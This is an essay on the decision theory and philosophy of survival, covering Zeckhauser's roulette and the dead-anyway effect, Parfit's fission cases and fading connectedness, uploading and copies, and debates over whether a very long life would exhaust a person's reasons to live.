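Bostrom summarises a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which a society may go through a period when it is advanced enough to build weapons that could destroy it but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster economic growth can shorten this period and so improve the society's chance of surviving in the long run, even if it adds to the danger at first.

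Bostrom also describes a 2024 paper in which Jones applies his approach to artificial intelligence that speeds up growth but carries a constant annual risk of human extinction. How long it is worth running such a system depends strongly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. People should tolerate much more total risk if the system also reduces deaths from other causes. Similarly, if the technology in the doubling example would also double the person's expected lifespan, and every year counts equally, she should accept any risk up to about 50% even if she starts with 200 units.

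When utility has a ceiling, some risks are not worth taking for any amount of money. With u(c) = 1 − 1/c, a person with 20 units already has 95% of the highest utility she could reach, so she should refuse any risk of immediate death above 5%, whatever the payment. *The fallacy of the one-sided bet*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes students with a much lower limit. They commonly say that no sum would get them to accept a one-in-a-billion chance of immediate death, but the post points out that they will cross a street to save $1.

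A ceiling on utility can't easily explain both choices. To refuse every sum, the students would have to be within a billionth of the highest utility that money could give them, and then a dollar would hardly be worth crossing the street for. At a value of $3 million per statistical life, avoiding a one-in-a-billion risk of death is worth about a third of a cent. Perhaps the students refuse to put a price on death when someone asks them to.

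### One bullet or four

The formula for the value of a statistical life has p, the chance of survival, in the denominator, so an agent that is likely to die should pay more for a small increase in it. Most people find this hard to believe when they meet it in a puzzle that decision theorists credit to the economist Richard Zeckhauser.

A kidnapper forces a woman to play one round of Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver, but lets her pay to have one bullet removed first. Should she pay more if the gun holds one bullet, so that her risk of death falls from 1/6 to 0, or if it holds four, so that it falls from 4/6 to 3/6? Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, note that people usually value removing the only bullet more. Psychologists call this the certainty effect, in which a given change in probability seems more important when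 it makes an outcome certain or impossible.

Expected-utility theory gives the opposite answer if money is worthless to her after death. Suppose she has 100 units and her utility is the square root of what she keeps. With one bullet, her expected utility is 5/6 × 10, or 8.33. She should pay up to 30.6 units to remove it, because surviving for certain with 69.4 units also gives her 8.33. With four bullets, her expected utility is 2/6 × 10, or 3.33. She should pay up to 55.6 units to remove one, because a 3/6 chance of surviving with 44.4 units also gives her 3.33. So she should be willing to pay nearly twice as much to remove one bullet out of four as to remove the only one.

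We can reach the same answer without choosing a utility function. Suppose the kidnapper with the four-bullet gun tosses a coin before he fires. If it lands heads, he fires one of three chambers that are all loaded. If it lands tails, he fires one of the other three, which hold only the bullet she can pay to remove. Her risk is still 4/6, or 3/6 if she pays. After heads, she dies whether or not she has paid, and the money would have been no use to her. So she can decide as if the coin will land tails, in which case paying cuts her risk from 1/3 to 0. That must be worth more than cutting it from 1/6 to 0.

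Another consequence, which most people find even stranger, is that she should pay exactly as much to remove one bullet from a gun loaded with four as to remove both bullets from a gun loaded with two.

One reader of *Another Rationality Test* (2011), a blog post about the puzzle, asked whether someone who doesn't care what she leaves behind would pay everything she had in both cases. She would if life without money were nearly as good as her present life. If her utility is the square root of her wealth, having nothing is as bad as being dead, so she always keeps some money.

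Someone who would still pay more to remove the only bullet than to remove one of four might be paying to end her terror as well as the risk, since she would still be terrified with three bullets left. If she values that relief enough, her choice can be rational, but then the p × u(c) model omits something she cares about. If she feels no such relief and doesn't care what happens to her money after she dies, the coin argument seems right, and I think her intuition is mistaken.

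### What money is worth to the dead

A person who is likely to die will probably never use the money she saves, so she has less reason to save it. Pratt and Zeckhauser call this the dead-anyway effect. They write that someone with a fatal disease may rationally spend virtually all her wealth on a small chance of a cure. She could do so without valuing her life more than a healthy person does.

The effect depends on money being worth less to her if she dies. In an online discussion titled *Zeckhauser's roulette*, one commenter found it strange to assume that a player has no heirs and that her money vanishes when she dies. To include heirs, we can give each amount of money w one utility if she lives, A(w), and another if she dies, D(w). By the same reasoning as before, the value of a statistical life becomes

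(A(w) − D(w)) / (p × A′(w) + (1 − p) × D′(w)).

The denominator is the average value to her of one more unit of money, whether she lives to spend it or leaves it to someone else. If she expects to die, that value depends mostly on how much she cares about leaving money to her heirs.

Suppose again that she has 100 units of money. In every row of the table below, the money she keeps if she lives adds its square root to her utility, and living with all 100 units gives her 10 more utility than dying and leaving them behind. The rows differ only in how much she values money she leaves to her children.

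| Value of money left to her children | Most she will pay to remove the only bullet | Most she will pay to remove one of four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6 | 55.6 |
| The same as if she lived | 30.6 | 30.6 |
| Twice as much as if she lived | 30.6 | 21.0 |

The price of removing the only bullet is the same in every row because she is then sure to survive, so all the money she pays is money she would have lived to spend. With four bullets, removing one still leaves her an even chance of dying, in which case her children bear the cost. If she values money equally whether she lives or dies, the dead-anyway effect disappears. If her children would need the money more without her, the effect reverses, and she should pay less for a little extra safety when she is in greater danger.

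Pratt and Zeckhauser think that people usually value money more if they live than if they die, but they accept that a parent whose family depends on her earnings may be an exception. Buying life insurance may be a sign that she values money more if she dies, although she may only want the tax advantages.

The argument also assumes that people can't move money between the outcome in which they live and the one in which they die. *The Dead-anyway Effect Revis(it)ed* (2002), the working paper behind Breyer and Felder's *Mortality Risk and the Value of a Statistical Life* (2005), points out that Pratt and Zeckhauser's explanation assumes there are no markets for annuities or life insurance. If the woman with no heirs could sign over her estate to an insurer that would pay her more if she lived, on fair terms that accounted for any bullet she had removed, she would pay up to 16.7 units to remove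 the only bullet and 33.3 to remove one of four. Both amounts are lower than they would be without the contract, but she would still pay more when she was in greater danger.

### Spending other people's money

A second effect can outweigh the dead-anyway effect when one person faces a large risk. Each dollar she pays makes her poorer, so the next is harder to give up. Pratt and Zeckhauser imagine people who live near a toxic waste dump and together pay $1 million to prevent a tenth of an expected death. One person facing the whole one-in-ten risk probably wouldn't pay that much, and most people couldn't.

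Neither effect is a good guide to spending public money. A dying patient may place little value on her own money, but most of the taxpayers who fund her treatment will live and have other uses for theirs. Pratt and Zeckhauser therefore ask what people would agree to before they knew who would be in danger. If everyone were equally wealthy, people would want the last dollar spent on each group to reduce the risk of death by the same amount, whether the group's risk was high or low, because this would give each person the best overall chance of survival for the money. Someone who agreed to this while healthy might later be refused a treatment on which she would gladly spend everything she owned.

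## What has to continue for an agent to have survived?

A survival probability has no definite value until someone decides what counts as surviving. Suppose a machine scans a woman's body, destroys it and builds two exact copies in different cities. Each copy has an independent 90% chance of lasting the year. The woman's chance of surviving the year is 99% if she survives as long as either copy does, 90% if she survives only as the copy in the first city, and zero if she survives only as long as her original body. She could know everything about the machine and the copies and still not know which of these probabilities to maximise.

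A criterion of personal identity is a rule for deciding whether a later person is the same person as an earlier one. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguishes this sameness from likeness. Two white billiard balls may be exactly alike, but they are still two balls. Painting one red changes how it looks, but it remains the same ball. A person who asks whether she will survive wants to know whether someone in the future will be her, however much she has changed.

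### Bodies, brains and chains of memory

Physical criteria tie a person to her body, or to the living animal she seems to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* explains that they fit the ordinary belief that each of us was once a foetus, which had no memories or plans to pass on. They fit brain transplants less well. If surgeons moved a woman's brain into another body, these criteria would imply that she stayed behind with an empty head while someone else woke up with her memories. That leads some people to identify her with her brain instead.

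Most philosophers writing on the subject since the early twentieth century prefer a psychological criterion. The simplest version, on which a person is anyone whose experiences she can remember, leads to a contradiction. Suppose a student pays a library fine and still remembers it as a middle-aged lawyer. In old age she remembers her legal career but has forgotten the fine. The lawyer would then be the student and the old woman would be the lawyer, but the old woman would not be the student.

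The usual solution is to distinguish psychological connectedness from psychological continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links between a person at two times, such as memories, intentions and lasting beliefs. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of such links. The old woman is continuous with the student because each is connected to the lawyer, even if she has few direct links to the student. Connectedness can be stronger or weaker, whereas a later person either is or isn't the same person as an earlier one.

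These criteria almost always agree in ordinary life, but unusual surgery can make them disagree. Parfit imagines that all his brain cells have a fatal defect and that surgeons can replace them with healthy replicas. In one procedure, they replace a hundredth of his brain in each of a hundred operations, so the same brain continues to exist throughout. In the other, they remove all the old parts before inserting any new ones, which destroys his brain and gives him another. Either way, he ends up with the same new cells in the same places. A survival maximiser that identified itself with its brain would have to treat the first procedure as safe and the second as certain death.

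### When one person becomes two

Parfit thinks this difference can't matter, and he argues for this using fission, the division of one person into two. People have survived losing the use of half their brain. Suppose either half of a woman's brain could support her whole mental life. If surgeons destroy one half and move the other into a new body, one person wakes up with her memories and character, and she seems to have survived.

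Now suppose they move both halves, each into a different body. Two people wake up, and each is related to her exactly as the single survivor was. They can't both be her, because then they would be the same person. Neither is a better candidate than the other, so neither is her. But if her relation to the single survivor contained everything that matters in survival, so does her relation to each of these two. Parfit concludes that some mixture of continuity and connectedness is what matters, rather than identity.

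He compares this to a community in which every child has a twin and suffers if the twin dies. When the first triplets are born, their parents might worry that these children have no twins. They would soon see that a child needs at least one sibling, and that the word "twin" had never been important.

Many philosophers accept that a person who divides ceases to exist. On this non-branching view, she survives only if exactly one later person is continuous with her. Suppose each half-brain transplant has an independent 90% chance of working. If surgeons transplant one half and destroy the other, she has a 90% chance of surviving. If they transplant both, her chance of surviving is only 18%, because she survives only if exactly one transplant works. There is an 81% chance that both work, in which case she ceases to exist. A survival maximiser that held this view would choose to have half of its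 healthy brain destroyed. If it cared instead about whether at least one person continuous with it woke up, it would choose to have both halves transplanted, which would raise the chance of that from 90% to 99%.

Parfit's second argument is that if a person's identity just consists in facts about her body and mind, then only those facts can matter, and whether we call a later person "her" is a question about language. The philosopher Mark Johnston replies that the smaller facts may matter because together they make up her continued existence, which is important. Parfit responds with the example of a man who will never regain consciousness but whose heart still beats. If the heartbeat has no value in itself, Parfit argues, it can't gain any by letting us describe the man as alive. Someone who values biological life for its own sake will reject this comparison, so Parfit's case depends more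 on the argument from fission.

### Can identity still matter?

A defender of identity can deny that anyone dies in fission. The philosopher David Lewis proposed that two people had shared a body and every thought all along, until the surgeons separated them, much as two roads may share a stretch before they fork. If so, fission need not be a case of continuity without identity. Parfit responds that because the two people share the same thoughts before the operation, those thoughts are continuous with both later lives. But the first person will live only one of those lives, so he has the relation Parfit cares about to someone who will never be him.

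Noonan (2024) argues in *The fission argument cannot be correct* that Parfit can't defend the claim that a woman would survive the single transplant but not the double one. But he accepts that Parfit has a good reply to anyone who doubts that fission preserves what matters. The reply is that a person offered the two operations has no evident reason to prefer the single one.

Munoz Corcuera (2024), in *Is What Matters Present in a Fission Scenario*, thinks that defenders of identity should hold that something important is missing after fission, even though two people wake up who remember the woman's life. This position is consistent but hard to believe, because it implies that destroying half a healthy brain would be a benefit worth some sacrifice.

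Others say that a person's existence is a further fact, beyond the facts about her body and mind. Parfit objects by imagining operations that replace 1% of her cells with duplicates, or 2%, and so on up to 100%. If there were always a fact about whether she survived, replacing a few more cells would at some point mean death, and nobody could discover that point. *The Further Fact View of Personal Identity* (2001), a doctoral dissertation, defends a sharp border of this kind in a similar series of cases. It also argues that what matters is continuing to be conscious or becoming conscious again, and that this requires identity. A hidden border is possible, but a survival maximiser that believed in one could only guess at its chance of surviving many of these operations.

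Gustafsson (2017) agrees with Parfit's conclusion but argues, in *The unimportance of being any future person*, that Parfit's original argument doesn't refute the claim he meant it to refute, that what matters is being identical with someone alive at the later time. Gustafsson then develops a version that he thinks succeeds.

### Caring less about a distant self

If connectedness is part of what matters, a person may have less reason to care about herself in the distant future. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) uses this to argue against the view that a rational person must care equally about every part of her future. He assumes that distance in time is no reason to care less, but he is much more closely connected to the person he will be tomorrow than to the person he will be in forty years. Since connectedness is one of his reasons for caring about his future, he thinks it can be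 rational to care less about pain in forty years than about the same pain tomorrow.

To see what this does to the wish to survive, suppose a woman's concern for her later self fades at a steady rate d, so that she gives a moment t years away a weight of e^(−dt). At a constant hazard rate h, her chance of being alive then is about e^(−ht). If every year is equally good, that moment is worth e^(−(h + d)t) to her now. Adding up all future moments gives

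value of her future = 1/(h + d) years.

With no fading, this is the familiar 1/h. With fading of 2% a year, the result is very different.

| Annual hazard rate | Value without fading | Value with 2% fading |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 33.3 years |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 47.6 years |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 49.8 years |
| 0 | no limit | 50 years |

Once her hazard rate is 0.1%, removing all remaining risk forever would add only 2.4 years to the value of her future. She would accept an immediate risk of death of up to 4.8% to become immortal, whereas without fading she would accept any risk short of certainty. Her concern for herself is nearly satiated even though she expects every moment of her life to be good. In year 500 she will enjoy herself as much as she does today, and she will value the years then ahead of her as highly as she values the coming years now.

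The ceiling depends on her concern fading all the way to zero. Suppose it never falls below 10% of its present strength, perhaps because some deep traits of character last forever. At a hazard rate of 0.1%, her future is then worth about 143 years, and removing the hazard makes its value unlimited. The ceiling would also disappear if each year were 2% better than the last, because the improvement would exactly cancel the fading and restore the figures in the middle column.

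Assuming that the links fade at a steady rate is also a simplification. Parfit points out that a person's links to herself tomorrow are hardly closer than her links to herself next month, so they should fade little at first. An event such as a brain injury could weaken them a great deal at once.

There are several objections to the idea that concern should fade. One is that all parts of a person's future are equally hers. Parfit replies that his cousins and his children are all equally his relatives, in a sense that has no degrees, but that this gives his cousins no claim to an equal share of his estate. Parfit had also argued that if an important relation comes in degrees, it can't be irrational to think that its importance does too. Shelly Kagan persuaded him that this was mistaken, because there could be exceptions, and psychological connectedness might be one of them.

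Parfit argues that no one can defensibly dismiss the weakening of connectedness, since it is one of the two relations, along with continuity, that give us reason to care about our future. A critic could answer that continuity alone is enough, and that continuity need not fade. The way we anticipate pain seems to support this answer. A woman who learns that she will be tortured in forty years is unlikely to feel much relief on hearing that she will have forgotten today by then.

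Her fear may depend on a different kind of link. Weber, in *Anticipation and Prudential Concern*, explains anticipation through phenomenal continuity, the way one experience flows into the next in a single stream of consciousness. On his account, anticipating an experience doesn't require being the person who will have it. Parfit is more sceptical and suggests that such fear may have no ground once we stop believing in a further fact. He allows that a person might have no special reason to care about her own future, though he thinks nobody can prove or refute this. If it were true, she could still want to survive for the sake of her children or her work.

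Fading also makes some reckless-looking behaviour harder to criticise as irrational. Parfit describes a boy who hardly identifies with the man he will become, and who starts smoking although he knows that it may kill him painfully in fifty years. Parfit concludes that we should call the boy's choice morally wrong, because it imposes on his later self a risk that would be wrong to impose on anyone else.

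### Seven hundred years or a million

Gustafsson and Kosonen ask in *Prudential Longtermism* whether people alive today should, for their own sakes, care mainly about what happens more than a century from now. The weak version of their thesis is that a person can expect more years of life after the next 100 years than during them, and the strong version is that she can expect at least 10,000 times as many.

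If medicine stopped ageing and everyone kept the 0.13% annual risk of death that Americans aged 30 faced in 2019, expected lifespan would be about 770 years. A person would have a 27% chance of living for 1,000 years and a 0.00022% chance of living for 10,000. These figures leave out wars and global catastrophes. Someone who would otherwise expect 50 more years meets the weak standard if she thinks such medicine has more than an 8% chance of working for her. Even if it were certain to work, she could expect only about seven times as many years after the next century as during it. To meet the strong standard, her annual risk of death would have to be no more than about one in a million.

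Fading greatly reduces these numbers, as Gustafsson and Kosonen recognise. If value fades by 2% a year, the 770 years are worth about 47, and only about 12% of that value comes after the first century. A guaranteed 50 years would be worth about 32. So the medicine multiplies her expected lifespan by 15 but makes her future only about one and a half times as valuable to her.

Cryonics is the storage of a brain at a very low temperature after legal death in the hope of reviving it. If the process erased a woman's memories, reviving her brain could still preserve what matters on a physical criterion, but not on one that requires psychological continuity. A revived person could also die in an accident that destroyed her brain. Gustafsson and Kosonen therefore think cryonics meets the weak standard at most, though it might allow someone to survive until a better method arrived.

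Their better method is uploading, which means scanning a brain and simulating it on a computer. The simulation might not be conscious, and if only experiences make a life go well, it would then be worth nothing to the person. If it is conscious and psychological continuity is what matters, she has what matters for as long as somebody keeps the simulation running. If connectedness is what matters, her stake in the simulation may disappear as it changes.

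Gustafsson and Kosonen also consider a compromise, in which continuity weakens along the chain. If each yearly self keeps a fraction w of the previous one's psychology, a self two years away counts for w², one three years away for w³, and so on. An endless simulation then counts for a total of w/(1 − w) years, which is 49 years if w is 98%. Each self would have to keep 99.9999% of the previous one's psychology to meet the strong standard, and about 99.3% to meet the weak one. Gustafsson and Kosonen doubt that simulations would remember so much. Each self has a reason to want its successor to remember it, but much less reason to want that successor to remember its distant ancestors, and old memories use up storage.

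*The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* raises a more basic problem for people who hope to survive by uploading. It argues that survival is worth wanting only if identity is a further fact beyond psychological and physical patterns, but that uploading can preserve a person only if identity consists of certain such patterns. Someone who agrees with Parfit, however, may want the pattern to continue without caring about identity. The dilemma has force only if that wish is unreasonable.

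Gustafsson and Kosonen suggest that a person who is unsure which criterion is right can weigh them by probability. Suppose she can either live for ten more years in her body or undergo an upload that destroys her brain and has a hazard rate of 0.1%. Without fading, she should upload if she thinks there is more than a 1% chance that uploading preserves what matters. With 2% fading, the threshold rises to about 19%, because the upload is worth only 47.6 years to her.

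She might also look for a procedure that satisfies several criteria at once. The philosopher Barry Dainton suggests gradually replacing the brain with digital parts, which he thinks could keep a single stream of consciousness going throughout.

### Adding up several futures

Uploading also makes it possible to create many simulations of the same person. Gustafsson and Kosonen compare two ways for that person to value them. On the total view, she adds up the well-being in every branch, weighting each moment by its link to her. On the average view, she treats branching like a lottery that gives her an equal chance of becoming each successor.

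| Option | First simulation | Second simulation | Total view | Average view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 years | none | 4 | 4 |
| A+ | 4 years | 1 year | 5 | 2.5 |
| B | 3 years | 3 years | 6 | 3 |

They argue that B is better than A. A+ contains everything in A and adds one good year, so it should be at least as good as A. B takes one year from the first simulation but gives two to the second, so it should be better than A+. Gustafsson and Kosonen (2022) similarly argue in *Do Lefty and Righty Matter More Than Lefty Alone?* that a person who divides does better if both resulting people have good lives than if only one does.

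The average view has the ugly consequence that a person should sometimes prefer a future that contains suffering to one in which all her branches are happy. Suppose she will have one simulation with a well-being of 13. Adding two more with a well-being of 1 each lowers the average to 5, while adding one with a well-being of −1 lowers it only to 6, so she should prefer the second option. The total view is strange too, because it implies that for any number of wonderful simulations, she should prefer a sufficiently large number whose lives are barely worth living.

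A third way of counting fits Parfit's remark about siblings. A person might care only about how well her best branch does, because she wants someone to carry on and doesn't mind how many do. For her, A and A+ are equally good, and B is worse than both. She would reject the claim that two years gained in one branch make up for one lost in another.

These views differ on whether copies are worth making. If a woman has two copies that each have a 90% chance of lasting the year, she has 1.8 expected survivors on the total view, and every further copy adds another 0.9. On the average view, a second running copy adds nothing, because a lottery between two 90% chances is still a 90% chance. If she wants only that at least one copy lasts, her chance of getting that is 99%, and each further copy adds less than the one before. The backup schemes for indefinite survival rely on this last way of counting.

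Gustafsson and Kosonen use the total view to reach the strong version of their thesis. They argue that if each simulation creates more simulations, the growing numbers can outweigh the fading links. However, the speed of light limits this growth. If the number of copies can grow only as the cube of time, as Sandberg and Armstrong calculated, then fading at any steady rate eventually outpaces the growth, and the total value has a ceiling. That ceiling could still be very high if a small region of space can hold many simulations.

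They accept that, on this view, tiny chances of enormous value may dominate a person's decisions, as in the Lifespan Dilemma. A ceiling on utility would prevent such chances from dominating here too.

Parfit holds that continuity runs along a chain in only one direction in time. A person who divides is continuous with both of the resulting people, but they aren't continuous with each other (Parfit 1993). So before the copying, the woman has a 99% chance of having a successor at the end of the year. Immediately afterwards, each copy has only a 90% chance, although the danger hasn't increased. Each copy then has a reason to copy itself again.

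For the same reason, a backup made on Monday would not save the person who died on Friday, since the restored copy would continue only Monday's self. *Fission, sameness, and survival* argues that Parfit's own definitions don't allow this restriction, and that the relation he cares about also holds across branches. If so, each copy could survive through the other. But then a man facing execution should hardly worry as long as someone who split off from him years ago is safe.

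### Learning, forgetting and rewriting oneself

A survival maximiser doesn't have to avoid learning if it counts survival by continuity. It can change as much as it likes, as long as each stage is continuous with the one before. *PHL471*, a set of lecture notes on Parfit's early work, includes his imaginary case of immortal bodies whose personalities keep changing. Such a being could be continuous with someone from a million years ago yet have nothing in common with her.

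If an agent counts survival by psychological connectedness, what has to continue depends on how it measures connectedness. Gustafsson and Kosonen use the share of the earlier self's psychology that the later self keeps or remembers. A woman who learns Portuguese without forgetting anything loses nothing on this measure. If they had instead used the share of the later self's psychology that came from the earlier one, every new fact she learned would lower that share, and an agent maximising its survival would do best to avoid learning anything new.

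Even learning that causes some loss can be worthwhile. In the 1/(h + d) formula, an extra percentage point of fading does as much harm as an extra percentage point of hazard. Suppose a sailor has a hazard rate of 3% and fading of 1%, which makes his future worth 25 years. If retraining for a job on land would cut his hazard rate to 1% but raise his fading to 2% by changing him, his future would be worth 33.3 years, so he should retrain. The safer such an agent already is, the less it will change to become safer. If the sailor's hazard rate were already 0.1%, training could lower it by at most a tenth of a point, so he should refuse any change made purely for safety that raised his fading by more than that.

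An agent might also change for reasons other than survival. If it has a 0.1% chance of being destroyed each year and its links to its later self fade by 2% a year, a change that made every later year 25% better would be worth having even if it raised the fading to 2.5%. Breaking a link isn't always a loss, either. A woman who hopes to become less cruel presumably doesn't care less about the kinder person she may become.

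An agent that cared only about keeping its psychology intact until a given date might do best to switch itself off and have someone store it, because it would then reach that date unchanged, though it would have experienced nothing in between.

An agent that can rewrite itself must also judge each rewrite by the criterion it holds beforehand. If it used the criterion it would hold afterwards, it could give itself an excellent chance of lasting a million years by adopting a criterion that counts a mountain range as itself. The criterion must also specify which earlier version to compare with. Suppose each rewrite keeps 99% of the previous version's psychology. If the agent compares each version only with the one before it, it will accept every rewrite, and after 500 of them less than 1% of the original will remain. If it also requires at least half of the original to remain, it must stop after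 68.

Half seems an arbitrary limit for how much of an agent's psychology must last for the agent to survive. Parfit compares such questions to asking whether an audio system is still the same one after its owner has replaced half the parts. He says we might choose a limit for legal purposes, but we would be deciding where it lies rather than discovering it. An agent could avoid choosing a limit by maximising the expected share of its present psychology that lasts until the horizon, instead of the chance that this share is above the limit.

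This measure also works for agents that overlap. Parfit imagined beings that divide every spring and merge every autumn, and Gustafsson and Kosonen suggest that simulations might merge to avoid competing for computing power. If each merged being remembers the lives of all the branches, the agents are hard to count, but we can still say how much of each one's psychology lasts.

Suppose an agent has passed 60% of its memories and aims to a partner, and each has an independent 90% chance of reaching the horizon. The shared 60% has a 99% chance of lasting and the rest has a 90% chance, so the agent can expect 95.4% of its psychology to last. The man who wants someone with his knowledge and loyalties to look after an archive could treat that as his chance of survival. The man who wants to reach ninety himself would probably still put his chance at 90%, because sharing memories with a partner won't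 help him live that long.

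## Can a person run out of reasons to go on living?

Suppose a woman is sure that the person who wakes up in her bed fifty years from now will be her, whichever criterion of identity is right. She can still ask why she should want to be alive then. Her utility function represents how much she wants a longer life, but not why. If she ran out of reasons to go on living, a higher probability of survival would have no added value for her.

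### What death takes away

The philosopher Thomas Nagel (1970), in *Death*, argues that if death is bad for the person who dies, it is bad only because it takes good things away from her. In his view, being dead isn't an unpleasant state, and merely keeping a body working isn't good in itself. He observes that almost everyone would be indifferent between dying now and falling into a coma now that lasts twenty years and ends in death without waking.

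On this view, the value of a higher chance of survival depends on the life it might save. If a woman has 50 good years ahead of her and each counts equally, raising her chance of surviving today by one percentage point is worth half a year of good life to her. If she has five good years ahead, it is worth about 18 days, and if she has only the coma ahead, it is worth nothing.

Nagel sees no obvious age at which death stops being a loss. Keats died at 25 and Tolstoy at 82, and Keats lost more, but Nagel thinks it might still be terrible to die at 82, or even at 806. He argues that a normal human limit can be a misfortune, even though blindness isn't one for a mole, because people already know the goods that death will take from them, and from the inside a person's future seems to have no fixed end. In a revised version of the essay, Nagel adds that experience itself has positive value, so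 a life can be worth living even when its bad elements outweigh its good ones. If he is right, a conscious person might never run out of reasons to live, though enough suffering could outweigh them.

In *Letter to Menoeceus*, the Greek philosopher Epicurus argues that death isn't bad for the person who dies, because good and bad require awareness and the dead have none. He adds that we and our death never exist at the same time.

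Taken strictly, this means a higher chance of survival has no value in itself to the person. She could still look both ways before crossing a road, because injuries hurt and her death would grieve her family. But for her own sake, she would have to prefer a 10% risk of instant, painless death to a 10% risk of a broken leg.

Nagel replies that things can be bad for people who never feel them. If a man's friends betray him, he has suffered a misfortune even if he never finds out. If a brain injury leaves an intelligent adult with the mind of a contented baby, we pity him even though his condition doesn't bother him.

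The Roman poet Lucretius had a different argument for the Epicurean view: nobody is upset about not having existed before birth, so nobody should be upset about not existing after death. Nagel answers that a person who dies could have lived longer, but anyone born much earlier would have been somebody else. He later admitted that this might not be the whole explanation. If people grew from ancient spores that could have hatched thousands of years sooner, they would have missed many years of life, but he thinks they wouldn't feel about those years the way many people feel about death.

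An Epicurean can also want to live. McMahan (1988) considers the odd-sounding conclusion that continuing to live can be good even if death isn't bad. An agent that maximises expected utility only has to compare living with not living. If it prefers a good year to no year, it has the same reason as Nagel to take a precaution, whether or not it calls death an evil.

Epicurus gives another reason for not wanting ever more life. He thinks that someone free from pain and fear lacks nothing, and that the wise seek the most pleasant time and not merely the longest, just as people don't choose food by quantity alone. In his view, philosophy makes a mortal life enjoyable by removing the yearning for immortality. A person who reached this state would be satiated in length of life. She would still lose future enjoyment by dying, but she wouldn't feel she needed it.

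### Williams's argument

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought people's reasons to live would run out even if they never became wise in this way. His 1973 essay "The Makropulos Case" is named after a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, a 342-year-old woman whom an elixir has kept at age 42. She has become bored, cold and indifferent to everything.

Williams distinguishes between conditional and categorical desires. A person has a conditional desire only on the assumption that she will be alive. Greene (2017), in *Value in Very Long Lives*, gives the example of a dental procedure, which someone may want if she is going to live but wouldn't stay alive to have. A categorical desire, such as wanting to finish a book or see one's children grow up, gives a person a reason to stay alive.

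The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A person has a reason to live to some future time only if living until then offers some hope of satisfying the categorical desires she has now.
2. The person alive at that time must also be her, which requires her to keep much the same character, including some of the same categorical desires.
3. Someone with a fixed character can find only a limited range of experiences and projects worthwhile.
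4. If she lives long enough, she will get through all of them and become bored.
5. If she escapes boredom by acquiring entirely new desires, her life will no longer serve the desires she has now, and she may not even be the same person.
6. So if she lives long enough, she will reach a time that she now has no reason to want to reach.

Williams still thought that death harms someone who has unfulfilled categorical desires, because it comes too early. He thought it comes too late for someone who has outlived those desires.

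Suppose a woman has ten projects that will take thirty years each. If her reasons to live run out when she finishes, her utility rises for 300 years and then stays flat, as it did after ten years for the woman who wanted only ten years. Williams makes the stronger claim that her life would become intolerable, so her utility would fall after year 300 and she would have a reason not to live much longer.

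### Do desires have to run out?

The philosopher John Martin Fischer objected in 1994 that Williams had overlooked repeatable pleasures. According to the blog Against Professional Philosophy (2020), Fischer contrasts these with pleasures that exhaust themselves. Someone who climbs a mountain just to prove that she can has no reason to climb it again, but she may enjoy swimming in the sea for the rest of her life. Fischer accepts that people must space out repeatable pleasures, since constant repetition would spoil them.

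Whether spacing is enough depends on how well the pleasure recovers. If a man enjoys any dinner as much as ever after a month without it, about thirty recipes will keep his dinners enjoyable forever. Suppose instead that each repetition gives him 1% less pleasure than the one before, however long he waits. All his future dinners from one recipe are then together worth less than 100 first tastings, and those from thirty recipes less than 3,000. His total utility from dinners has a ceiling, but the next dinner always adds something, so he never becomes satiated. Greene mentions the philosopher Ben Bramble's view that repeated pleasures add nothing to a person's lifetime welfare. On that view, the man would be satiated once he had tried everything, though more dinners wouldn't make his life any worse.

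Williams could answer that a good dinner isn't the right kind of reason. Mitchell-Yellin's *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality* lists a fine meal among the typical objects of conditional desires. But he also notes the philosopher Connie Rosati's point that the same thing can be the object of a conditional or a categorical desire. For example, an old man may want to live until summer so that he can swim in the sea again. Some categorical desires may also be impossible to complete. A mathematician who wants to understand numbers will find that each proof raises new questions.

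Greene argues that boredom depends on how repetitive experiences seem, not on how repetitive they are. A diner who has forgotten her last visit to a restaurant can find the same meal at the same table exciting. Similarly, a very long-lived person who remembers recent years well and distant ones hardly at all could repeat her experiences every few centuries without noticing. Her character could stay the same throughout, so she would avoid boredom without needing new desires. But she would lose her direct memories of her earlier life, which matters if her concern for her future depends on psychological connectedness.

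He also suggests that future medicine might prevent boredom by changing the brain, much as existing drugs treat depression without turning the patient into someone else. To show that boredom is unavoidable, Williams would have to show that a person can't remain herself for long enough without becoming bored, which is hard to believe. But when a drug treats depression, we usually think it helps the patient feel reasons to live that she already has. If Makropulos really had nothing left to live for, a drug might give her new desires, but Williams could ask why she should want to take it.

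### Is boredom the real problem?

Everyday boredom is different from having no reason to live. Greene points out that a prisoner in solitary confinement may be bored because he has many desires and can't act on any of them. A person can also lose interest in life for a time and then regain it. Fischer thinks Williams sets too high a standard by asking for an endless life in which boredom would be unthinkable. According to Burley (2009), Fischer objects that we don't demand this of an ordinary life before calling it worthwhile. An endless life could contain a boring decade in every century and still be good overall.

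Bortolotti and Nagasawa (2009), in *Immortality without boredom*, distinguish situational boredom, which depends on a person's circumstances, from habitual boredom, which is more lasting. Drawing on psychological research on how boredom arises, they conclude that Williams has given no persuasive argument that an immortal with unchanging categorical desires must become bored. If someone is bored by every new activity, running out of activities can't have caused the boredom, and adding more won't help.

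Existing evidence can't tell us much about people who are 342. Danckert and Eastwood (2020), in *Boredom across the lifespan*, write that teenagers and people in their seventies are both deeply uneasy when they have too much time and nothing to do. Teenagers haven't lived long, so this counts a little against the idea that boredom simply builds up with age. But Danckert and Eastwood add that researchers have so far studied boredom in a narrow range of ages, and no study could include anyone who had lived for several centuries.

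Philosophers therefore rely heavily on imagination, and their imaginations differ. Greene quotes Nagel, who couldn't imagine becoming bored with life, wondering whether Williams was just more easily bored. In *Taking Stock of the Risks of Life Without Death*, the philosopher August Gorman accepts that someone might avoid boredom through endless new projects, a single project that never ends, or old projects she has forgotten. But each of these depends on traits that people probably can't assess in themselves, so Gorman concludes that nobody can be confident about how she would cope with living forever. *Holism, Particularity, and the Vividness of Life* (2022) also urges caution about Fischer's later suggestion that individual experiences could be endlessly fascinating. One of its arguments is that if meaning depends on a life as a whole, an immortal life wouldn't be recognisably human.

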